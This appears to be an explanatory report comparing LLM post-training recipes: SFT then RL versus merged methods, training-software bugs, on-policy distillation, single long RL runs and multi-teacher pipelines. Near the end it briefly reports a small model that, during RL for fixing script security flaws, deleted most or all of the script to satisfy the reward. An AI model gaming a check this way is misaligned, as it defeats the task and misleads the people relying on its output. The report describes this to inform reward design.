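ReLIFT is based on an experiment by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*. They grouped 1,000 mathematics questions by how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved them in eight attempts, then trained one copy of the model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better on questions the model had solved at least three times, and SFT did better on those it had never solved. SFT also made the model fail some questions it could answer before. ReLIFT stores each question the model fails in all eight attempts, along with a correct solution, and runs an SFT update when it has collected enough of them. The run needed only about 8,600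 of the 46,000 available demonstrations.

*SRFT* balances its losses using the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads probability more evenly over possible next tokens. HPT, by Lv and colleagues, uses only one of the two losses for each problem. With Qwen models, it uses SFT only if all eight responses are wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, it uses SFT if two or fewer are right.

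The first results favoured merging the stages. On six mathematics benchmarks, Yan and colleagues reported an average of 50.1 for LUFFY and 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and LUFFY used 59% as many GPU-hours. Lv and colleagues reported 52.7 for HPT and 46.5 for the two stages. But merging did not always help. When Yan and colleagues added the SFT loss to the reinforcement learning loss, the model averaged 40.1, below SFT alone (44.1) and reinforcement learning alone (45.5). In an early experiment for *SRFT*, however, training on a plain sum of the two losses was more efficient than training in two stages.

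### Two bugs and a low learning rate

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that the SFT runs used in many of these comparisons had not trained properly.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. A batch of examples is often too big for a GPU's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, sums the gradients and updates the weights once. DeepSpeed can save GPU memory by keeping the optimiser in the computer's main memory. With that option on, only the gradient from the first micro-batch reached the optimiser. In a batch of four micro-batches, three-quarters of the examples would have had no effect. The bug was easy to miss because the software gave no warning and the model still learned from the remaining examples. It entered DeepSpeed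 in September 2024, and the library has since adopted a fix from Limozin and colleagues.

The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework that uses DeepSpeed. OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one batch has 1,000 response tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another has 4,000 with an average loss of 0.5, the true average per token is 0.6. OpenRLHF's method gives 0.75, because each token in the short batch counts four times as much as each token in the long one.

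Limozin and colleagues measured the damage by repeating the SFT run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different combinations of fixes. The scores are averaged over three runs and over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
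| verl, a separate framework | 53.8 |

The repaired software closely matched verl, which is good evidence that no other large fault remained. The bugs also biased the comparison in favour of the merged methods. Those methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug lowered only the scores of their SFT baselines.

The problem with *SRFT* was its SFT baseline, which was trained with a tenth of LUFFY's SFT learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each weight update) and twice the batch size. Limozin and colleagues found that SFT averaged 48.3 with these settings and 53.8 with LUFFY's. The stronger baseline cut *SRFT*'s lead over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

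Limozin and colleagues could not check every baseline, because Ma and colleagues had not released their SFT configuration and Lv and colleagues had not described theirs in detail. The claim that the same bugs affected those two papers is therefore plausible but unverified.

### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then ran the two-stage pipeline in verl, with three passes of SFT over the 46,000 demonstrations, followed by 500 steps of GRPO. In each GRPO step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 128 problems. They also re-ran LUFFY and ReLIFT with their original settings, and took the other three methods' scores from those methods' papers. The Qwen column averages scores on six mathematics benchmarks, and the Llama column on five.

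| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY (re-run) | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT (re-run) | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |

On Qwen, the two separate stages beat the best merged method by 3.8 points. On Llama, they scored about twice as high as the best merged method, and SFT alone also scored much higher than that method.

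The difference between the models fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning depends on how often the starting model succeeds. Qwen2.5-Math had already seen many worked solutions before post-training, but Llama-3.1-8B is a general model with much less mathematics in its pretraining. Llama began reinforcement learning after SFT with a success rate of about 60% on the training problems, but in merged runs with LUFFY and ReLIFT its success rate never rose above 30% in 500 steps. Llama therefore had few successful responses of its own to learn from during most of a merged run.

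The demonstrations also had less influence in the merged runs. LUFFY's 500 steps use 64,000 demonstrations, counting repeats, while three passes of SFT use 138,000. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which also re-ran LUFFY for comparison, gives LUFFY's learning rate as $10^{-6}$. The learning rate in Limozin and colleagues' SFT stage peaked at $5\times10^{-5}$, fifty times higher. With separate stages, a developer can set a higher rate for imitation than for reinforcement learning, but LUFFY uses the same rate for both. Some of the gap may therefore come from the learning rate, and a merged method that sets it better might perform better.

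Other differences could also have affected the Qwen result. Limozin and colleagues used a version of GRPO with several later improvements, and they re-ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each. Their LUFFY run scored 46.3, below the 50.1 that Yan and colleagues reported. But SFT alone, which doesn't use GRPO, beat even the higher figure. The lead over *SRFT* and HPT is less certain because it depends on the reinforcement learning stage and on scores from other laboratories. The gap on Llama is too large for these differences to explain easily.

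All these models were trained on mathematics, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. Limozin and colleagues also did not test a merged method that starts from a properly trained SFT model. This would not reduce the number of stages, but it might work better than ordinary reinforcement learning on problems the SFT model still cannot solve.

### The 50-step run

Limozin and colleagues also shortened reinforcement learning from 500 steps to 50 and raised its learning rate fivefold. The model averaged 55.6 on the mathematics benchmarks, 1.4 points below the full run and still 2.4 points above *SRFT*. They estimated the arithmetic operations for this run and for two of the merged methods:

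| Training | Operations |
|---|---|
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| LUFFY | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| ReLIFT | 8.8 × 10¹⁹ |

SFT accounts for two-thirds of the operations in the short training run. One pass over a demonstration takes less compute than generating eight responses to the same problem and learning from them, and SFT prepared the model well enough that it needed only a little reinforcement learning.

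Only the short, 50-step run saved computing. By the same count, the 500-step run that scored 57.0 used about 14 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than twice as many as LUFFY. A developer with a fixed budget would do better to compare the merged methods with the 50-step run, which still outperforms them. Merging the stages therefore saved no computing here, although it left one run to manage instead of two. The estimates leave out the time GPUs spend waiting for long responses, so they probably understate the advantage of replacing reinforcement learning steps with SFT.

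### Scores outside mathematics

*SRFT* stayed ahead on subjects outside the training data. Limozin and colleagues averaged three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro.

| Training | ARC-Challenge | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 82.5 | 24.6 | 50.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 84.0 | 40.6 | 55.1 | 59.9 |
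| SRFT | 85.3 | 46.4 | 55.9 | 62.5 |

Nearly three-quarters of *SRFT*'s lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, so the gap of 5.8 points is about 11 questions. The *SRFT* scores come from its own paper. When Lv and colleagues compared *SRFT* with HPT, its code was not public, so they wrote their own version. It scored 36.8 on GPQA-Diamond and averaged 44.2 in mathematics, rather than the reported 53.2. Their version may have had faults, but until someone reproduces the original scores, the lead is weak evidence that merging the stages protects other abilities.

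The table also shows that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the GPQA-Diamond score from roughly the level of guessing to 40.6. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies with a similar pattern, in which SFT lowered performance on unfamiliar tasks and later reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss. Reinforcement learning could not fully recover the loss once SFT had badly overfitted the model to its examples.

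### Choosing an SFT model for reinforcement learning

Developers who keep the stages separate have to manage the transition between them, and the order matters a great deal. In experiments for *SRFT*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.5 after SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but 37.4 when the order was reversed. Reinforcement learning alone had reached 49.4, so the SFT stage that followed it erased most of the gain.

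The developer also has to choose which SFT checkpoint to use for reinforcement learning, and the one with the best score may be the wrong choice. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and compared their mathematics scores before and after reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

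Eight passes over the same dataset gave a better score after SFT than two, but a worse one after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B-Base, more passes lowered the final score even though SFT had raised the model well above its starting level. Short examples were misleading in a similar way. The model learned them quickly because they were close to what it already wrote, but it then gained less from reinforcement learning than a model trained on a random selection.

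Kang and colleagues found that Pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts, is a better guide. GRPO can't improve a model that solves some problems every time and the rest never. Pass@64 can help identify such a model, but the single-attempt score can't. If the model scores 30% on a single attempt, its Pass@64 is also 30%. A model that solves every problem in 30% of its attempts has the same single-attempt score but a Pass@64 of almost 100%.

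They measured how well each guide ranked the checkpoints by their final scores, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking:

| Choice to make | Model | Single-attempt score | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Which examples to use | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.94 |
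| Which examples to use | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The loss on held-out demonstrations worked almost as well for the first kind of choice, with rankings of 0.94 and 0.90. But it can't be used to compare models trained on different kinds of examples, because typical loss differs between datasets. Measuring Pass@64 requires many responses per problem, but it takes far less compute than a trial run of reinforcement learning for each checkpoint. Both models in the table were Instruct versions, so the figures may not apply to base models.

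### Preserving variety during SFT

A developer can also change the SFT stage so that the model starts reinforcement learning with more varied responses. SFT pushes the probability of each token in a demonstration towards 100%, which can make a model overconfident and its responses too similar to one another. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CurioSFT to limit both problems.

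CurioSFT adds a second loss that pulls the model towards a flattened version of its own predictions. A slowly updated copy of the model supplies these predictions, and raising their "temperature" flattens them. At a temperature of 1.3, for example, probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% become about 62%, 24% and 14%. The tokens keep their ranking, so most of the extra variety goes to tokens that already had a reasonable probability. The method flattens predictions most where the copy's predictions are uncertain, often at words such as "wait" that open a new line of reasoning. It hardly changes confident predictions, such as numbers and names.

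Simply rewarding high entropy during SFT did not work. It encouraged every possible token equally, including senseless ones, and the average mathematics score slipped from 48.5 to 48.1. CurioSFT raised the score to 51.0, and its advantage doubled after reinforcement learning:

| SFT method (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 48.5 | 53.7 |
| CurioSFT | 51.0 | 58.7 |

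The final gain was smaller with other starting models, at 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each SFT step also took about 25% longer.

The plain SFT baseline may again have been too weak. For SFT, Wang and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate and four times the batch size that Limozin and colleagues used. Both papers use the same base model and source of training problems, although Wang and colleagues had another model clean up the wording of the questions. Excluding Minerva, a mathematics benchmark that the two papers score differently, CurioSFT followed by reinforcement learning averages 59.4 on the other five benchmarks, and the plain pipeline of Limozin and colleagues averages 59.6. Better settings for ordinary SFT therefore seem to improve results about as much as CurioSFT did over its own baseline. Testing whether the two improvements add up would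 require running CurioSFT with the stronger settings.

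## Training small reasoning models by distillation or one long reinforcement learning run

Many of the demonstrations in those mathematics experiments came from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model than the ones trained on them. Developers of small models can go further and replace most of the pipeline with distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". They can also shorten the pipeline by doing reinforcement learning in one uninterrupted run with fixed settings, instead of splitting it into phases. Distillation has needed much less computing in direct comparisons, but someone has to train the teacher first. Single runs have matched more complicated schedules in mathematics, though they too started from distilled models.

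### SFT on a teacher's answers and on-policy distillation

The simplest form of distillation is SFT on the teacher's answers. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024 after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers to 800,000 prompts. SFT on another model's text gives the student no practice in correcting its own mistakes. The student can also pick up the teacher's confident style without the accuracy.

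In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. This is the "reverse" KL divergence, averaged over the student's text. SFT on the teacher's answers minimises the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the teacher's text. Most implementations look only at the token that the student actually wrote, and give it the advantage

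$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the question is "What is 3 + 4 × 5?" and the student adds first, writing "3 + 4 = 7, and 7 × 5 = 35". The table uses invented probabilities.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3", which begins the addition | 50% | 2% | −3.22 |
| "7", the result of 3 + 4 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
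| "35", the final answer | 98% | 97% | −0.01 |

GRPO would give every token of this response the same negative advantage, even the correct sum 3 + 4 = 7. On-policy distillation puts nearly all the penalty on the decision to add first. The wrong answer gets almost no penalty because it follows from the text before it. Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real response to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began the phrases leading the student into plain arithmetic, and the wrong final answer was not penalised.

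A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information about a response of any length, while a teacher model gives a score for every token. The student can also train on short or partial responses, since the teacher can score them before they are finished. The teacher scores all the tokens in one parallel pass, which is much faster than generating them. This kind of distillation needs no reward model or checking program. In code that already has a KL penalty, a developer can implement it by replacing the reference model with the teacher and removing the reward.

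With this method, however, the teacher can only score what the student writes, so a student that never tries the right approach will not learn it. Developers therefore usually run SFT on the teacher's answers first.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning in Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba used both kinds of distillation for the six smaller Qwen3 models. The two largest models went through four stages: SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, SFT to add a mode that answers without reasoning, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. Alibaba trained the smaller models with SFT on the large models' answers, then with on-policy distillation from one of the large models.

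To compare on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, the developers started with one 8-billion-parameter model after SFT and trained it further with each method, using only mathematics and programming prompts. LiveCodeBench in the table is a programming test.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' answers | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
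| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

(The GPU-hours cover only the training after SFT.)

Distillation scored higher on every test with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Elsewhere the report describes distillation as needing a tenth of the compute of the full four-stage process, but this experiment measured only the last step of a two-step recipe.

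The developers also conclude that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The student's Pass@64 rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. Each test has 30 problems, so each gain is one extra problem, which is very little evidence.

### The replication by Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment on a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts, with answers from an Alibaba reasoning model, brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%.

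The company estimates that this second step took about a ninth of the computing that SFT would have needed for the same gain if the teacher's answers already exist, and about a thirtieth if the developer has to generate them. Nobody ran the longer SFT, so both estimates rely on the company's projection from its own results that SFT would reach 70% at about 2 million prompts. The company took the reinforcement learning score from Alibaba's report and did not rerun the reinforcement learning.

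The teacher in this replication was Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same base model. The company calculated its compute as if the teacher had been the 32-billion-parameter model. The experiment is good evidence that the method is efficient, but it recreated part of a model that anyone could already download.

In another experiment, the company started both methods from the same model. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computing. Reinforcement learning spends most of its computing searching for responses that work. Copying the policy it finds takes much less, but the search is still needed once to produce the teacher.

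The teacher can be an earlier version of the student rather than a stronger model. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, mixed with ordinary chat data, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on IF-Eval, the instruction-following test, fell from 85% to 79%. After on-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, the IF-Eval score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%. A developer can therefore restore much of what post-training taught a model without repeating it.

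### When a higher-scoring teacher does not help

Later work found that the choice of teacher matters more than the teacher's benchmark score. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared two teachers for the same student, R1-Distill-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. One teacher was R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same series. The other was JustRL-1.5B, which is the student model after a long run of reinforcement learning.

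The larger teacher scored slightly higher in mathematics than JustRL-1.5B, but the student gained nothing from it. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between their scores. Li and colleagues then made JustRL-1.5B the student and distilled R1-Distill-7B into it. JustRL-1.5B fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning, even though its teacher scored higher than it did. Distilling from R1-Distill-1.5B, a much weaker teacher, had almost exactly the same effect.

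They conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning, and that two models trained on the same data reason similarly regardless of size. To be useful, a teacher must have something to teach that the student has not seen in training. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, students learned far more from teachers that had gone through extra reinforcement learning than from teachers trained in the students' own pipeline.

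The student and teacher also need to be reasonably similar at the start. With a Qwen3 base model as the student, running SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation gave better results throughout training. The comparison run without SFT received no extra data in its place, so some of the gain may come from more training rather than the order of the steps. The result still suggests that dropping SFT is a poor way to simplify this recipe.

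Long responses can also make training unstable. Response limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. The instability began at the end of the responses and spread towards the beginning. Late in a long response, the student's text has drifted from anything the teacher would write, so the teacher's probabilities are a less reliable guide. Accuracy rose by 37 percentage points when the teacher took over a response from the student after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points when it took over after 16,000. This is a serious limit for a method that developers use to train reasoning models, and it could be worse for agents that work through hundreds of steps.

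### Who pays for the teacher

The 1,800 GPU-hours in Alibaba's comparison do not include training the teacher, which went through all four stages. Alibaba could spread that cost over six smaller models, and it wanted the large models anyway. A developer who needs only one small model in a field with no good teacher would have to build the long pipeline first. Where an open teacher exists, distillation is hard to beat on cost. The teacher must also provide probabilities for text the student wrote, which rules out commercial models that return only their own answers. The teacher and student normally have to split text into tokens the same way.

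The teacher's ability tends to limit how well the student can perform. The distilled 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, while the smaller of the two possible teachers scored 81.4%. The student also learns the teacher's faults, because the loss trains it to copy good and bad habits alike. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL reward "unhackable", because a student can only score well by doing what the teacher would probably do. That protects against exploits of a reward model, but not against the teacher's errors.

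Two methods try to loosen these limits. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds its training signal from an 8-billion-parameter model and a pair of 4-billion-parameter models, so it does not need a single stronger teacher. Each update took 20% longer than in ordinary on-policy distillation. In the tested setting, the pair was one model before and after reinforcement learning, so a developer would still have to run reinforcement learning, though on a smaller model. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) proposes ExOPD, a variant of on-policy distillation that extrapolates beyond the teacher. One version needs the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, which developers do not always release.

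### JustRL and schedules with many phases

Reinforcement learning isn't limited by a teacher model, because the reward comes from checking the answer. But it has a reputation for instability in small models, and during 2025 researchers responded by splitting runs into phases with different settings. DeepScaleR raised the limit on response length over three phases, from 8,000 to 16,000 to 24,000 tokens. FastCuRL alternated between shortening and lengthening responses over five phases. ProRL had eight phases, and its successor ProRL-V2 had nine, with a length penalty that changed on a schedule. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine reinforcement learning recipes for small models and found that eight split the training.

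He and colleagues tested whether this was necessary by running GRPO once, without changing anything partway through. Each update used eight responses to each of 256 problems, with a constant learning rate and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. A simple program marked answers right or wrong. The run had no KL penalty, so it needed no reference model.

They kept one common stabilising technique, "clip higher". PPO-style clipping usually lets the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one move equally far above and below 1, for example from 0.8 to 1.2. Clip higher raises the upper limit, here to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and keeps the responses varied.

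The researchers used the same settings for two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Each run took 32 GPUs about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. The scores are averages over nine mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Training | Average score | Token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | none | 37.7 | – |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | ProRL-V2 | 53.1 | 280 billion |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL | 54.9 | 140 billion |
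| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | none | 56.7 | – |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | QuestA | 63.8 | 260 billion |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | JustRL | 64.3 | 110 billion |

(QuestA adds partial solutions to the training problems as hints and splits the training into stages of different difficulty.)

JustRL came out slightly ahead in both comparisons. The halved token budget is less certain. He and colleagues calculated each budget by multiplying the number of responses by the maximum length, so it is an upper limit on the tokens generated. They also assumed that ProRL-V2 and QuestA discarded half of their prompts because the responses were all correct or all incorrect. Without that assumption, ProRL-V2's budget would be about 140 billion tokens, the same as JustRL's, and QuestA's would be about 130 billion.

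The first comparison also favours JustRL because all nine benchmarks were mathematical and JustRL trained only on mathematics, while ProRL-V2 also trained on programming, science, puzzles and instructions. The results still show that a small model can reach this level in mathematics without nine training phases, though the phases may have been useful for training ProRL-V2 on its wider range of tasks.

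### Two additions that lowered the score

Adding two techniques to JustRL produced the more surprising results. The first was a penalty for responses that came within 4,000 tokens of the length limit, a common way to discourage long-winded responses. The second was a checking program that accepted correct answers the simpler one rejected because of their format.

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
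| JustRL | 55% |
| With the length penalty | 50% |
| With the length penalty and the forgiving checker | 45% |

The penalty on long responses made the policy settle too early on a narrow set of responses. Its entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 in the plain run. The penalty was also unnecessary, because responses in the plain run shortened from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 in the first 1,000 updates.

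He and colleagues are less sure why the forgiving checker hurt. They suggest that strict marking may push the model to be more precise. They tested the forgiving checker only together with the penalty, so its effect alone is unknown. They also tried only two additions, a small sample, and do not claim that extra techniques never help. They advise starting with a plain run and adding something only when a particular problem appears. This seems right, since it is easy to add a technique to a recipe and people rarely test removing it.

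### Other subjects, longer answers and larger models

Both of JustRL's starting models had already learned to reason from larger models' answers, so the run did not replace distillation. To see what such runs add, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, including JustRL and ProRL-V2, with their starting models and divided each change in score into three parts. "Finishing" is answering before the token limit. "Reliability" is being right more often once an answer is complete. "Reach" is solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight completed answers, minus the reverse.

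Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The JustRL model improved on physics even though its training did not cover the subject, but between half and two-thirds of that gain came from finishing answers within the token limit. For ProRL-V2, the whole physics gain at its training limit of 8,000 tokens came from finishing more answers.

Some users could get the same benefit by allowing longer answers. Yang selected physics and mathematics problems on which reinforcement learning had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 64,000 tokens increased the starting models' accuracy on these problems from 44% to 80%, compared with 68% for the trained models within 4,000. Yang's definition of reach is strict because it excludes problems where the starting model ran out of tokens on any attempt. Even so, the starting models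 seem to have had most of the underlying ability before reinforcement learning. Long runs of this kind, whether in one phase or nine, mainly make a distilled model quicker and more dependable.

In *JustRL II* (2026), the MiniCPM RL Team gave the recipe a harder test by applying it to a 2-billion-parameter model with a limit of 128,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 61% to 74% in the first 150 updates, then stopped improving for the next 250. Responses grew from about 30,000 tokens to nearly 50,000, and more of them repeated themselves or hit the limit. Between 55% and 70% of the groups contained only correct or only incorrect responses, so the program discarded them, and more than half of the generated text was not used to train the model.

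The team's revised recipe reached 81% by update 334. It cleaned the training data, matched the difficulty of the problems to the model, and restored the learned value model that GRPO had removed from PPO. GRPO gives each response a single advantage, which provides very little information about which steps were good in a 50,000-token response, whereas a value model can distinguish good steps from bad ones. OpenBMB's *JustRL-II Base Model* page confirms that all the runs started from the same checkpoint, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The full recipe, which was no longer minimal, also improved the model in programming and instruction following, so reinforcement learning for small models can work beyond mathematics.

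The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives one encouraging result for larger models. Alibaba trained its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning problems in a single reinforcement learning run, without adjusting the settings by hand, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 updates. The run was one of four training stages and came after SFT on long reasoning.

Outside mathematics, the reward may need more attention than a fixed run allows. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to find and fix security problems in scripts. Its researchers tried reinforcement learning without SFT and concluded that SFT appeared necessary, although Alibaba had already distilled this model from larger ones. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes deleted most or all of a script, because an empty script has no security problems. The researchers recommend checking intermediate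 checkpoints by hand and revising the reward when this happens. A checker for mathematics answers is much harder to exploit in this way, which is probably partly why JustRL could run for 4,000 updates without intervention.

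## Why the pipelines of large developers have grown longer

Distillation and single long runs shorten the training of small models, but both have relied on larger models that went through more stages. The pipelines for those larger models have grown since 2022, from three training runs to more than twenty in some cases, even though developers have replaced PPO with algorithms that need fewer models.

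Developers say they use more stages because skills conflict when one run trains them all, separate teams can work in parallel, rewards that a model can exploit are safer late in training, and stages that need little compute prepare a model for those that need more. Few have published experiments that test these reasons, and the results are mixed.

### From Llama 3 to specialist models

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) outlines the main published recipes since InstructGPT. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta ran several rounds of RLHF with PPO and used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For Llama 3 in 2024, it dropped PPO but ran six rounds. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, used it to pick the best of several responses to each prompt, ran SFT on those responses and then ran DPO. Meta used the best models from each round to generate data for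 the next. The six rounds included about 18 training runs, and none used reinforcement learning.

*Tülu 3* then used three stages, and DeepSeek-R1 used four. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialist models with reinforcement learning, used their answers for SFT, and finished with one GRPO run on all kinds of task.

In 2026 many developers began to use multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) to merge specialist models. Xiaomi introduced the method in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek adopted it for its next model, where it entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning run, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Lambert and Timbers describe Nvidia's version as SFT followed by two rounds of distillation, but Nvidia's report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), includes a joint RLVR run between them.

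| Model | Main algorithms after SFT | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | PPO | three steps in sequence |
| Llama 3 (2024) | DPO | six rounds, each with a reward model, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | DPO, PPO with a checking program | three stages in sequence |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO | four stages in sequence |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | reinforcement learning, distillation | SFT, about six specialists in parallel, distillation |
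| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | GRPO, distillation | more than ten specialists in parallel, distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | GRPO, distillation | SFT, joint RLVR, two rounds of specialists and distillation |

The newest pipelines have grown more by adding parallel training runs than by adding sequential stages. DeepSeek-V4 trains more than ten specialists, each with SFT and then GRPO, and ends with a distillation, for a total of over 20 training runs. But the specialists do not depend on one another, so the longest chain has only three steps.

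### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

For MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters that uses 15 billion for each token, Xiaomi started with SFT on millions of examples. It then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. In the last stage, it trained a single student model by on-policy distillation, with the specialist for each kind of prompt as the teacher. By default, Xiaomi also adds a weighted advantage from a reward to the teacher's signal. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a model with seven specialists, leaves out the reward and the KL penalty towards a reference model.

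*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with twelve teachers, notes that adding teachers does not increase the compute needed for each update, because each response goes to only one of them. Distillation also needs fewer responses per prompt. Nvidia generated 16 for its joint RLVR run but only one for distillation, where more brought no benefit. For areas without a specialist, Nvidia used a frozen copy of the student from before distillation as the teacher, which tends to limit how much the student changes in those areas.

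The simple loss can still require complicated software. DeepSeek found that scoring only the token the student wrote gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. It therefore compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for all of the more than 100,000 possible next tokens. Storing these probabilities for every teacher would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves each teacher's last internal vector and recomputes them as needed. Motif 3's developers kept the single-token version, which uses fewer resources.

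Developers have also used the method for very small models. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 0.3-billion-parameter model, designed to run on users' devices, that learned from four specialists. Lambert lists OpenAI's latest GPT models as using the method, but gives no source for this.

Xiaomi compared the student before and after distillation with the best teacher for each benchmark. The table shows six of the 12 results.

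| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

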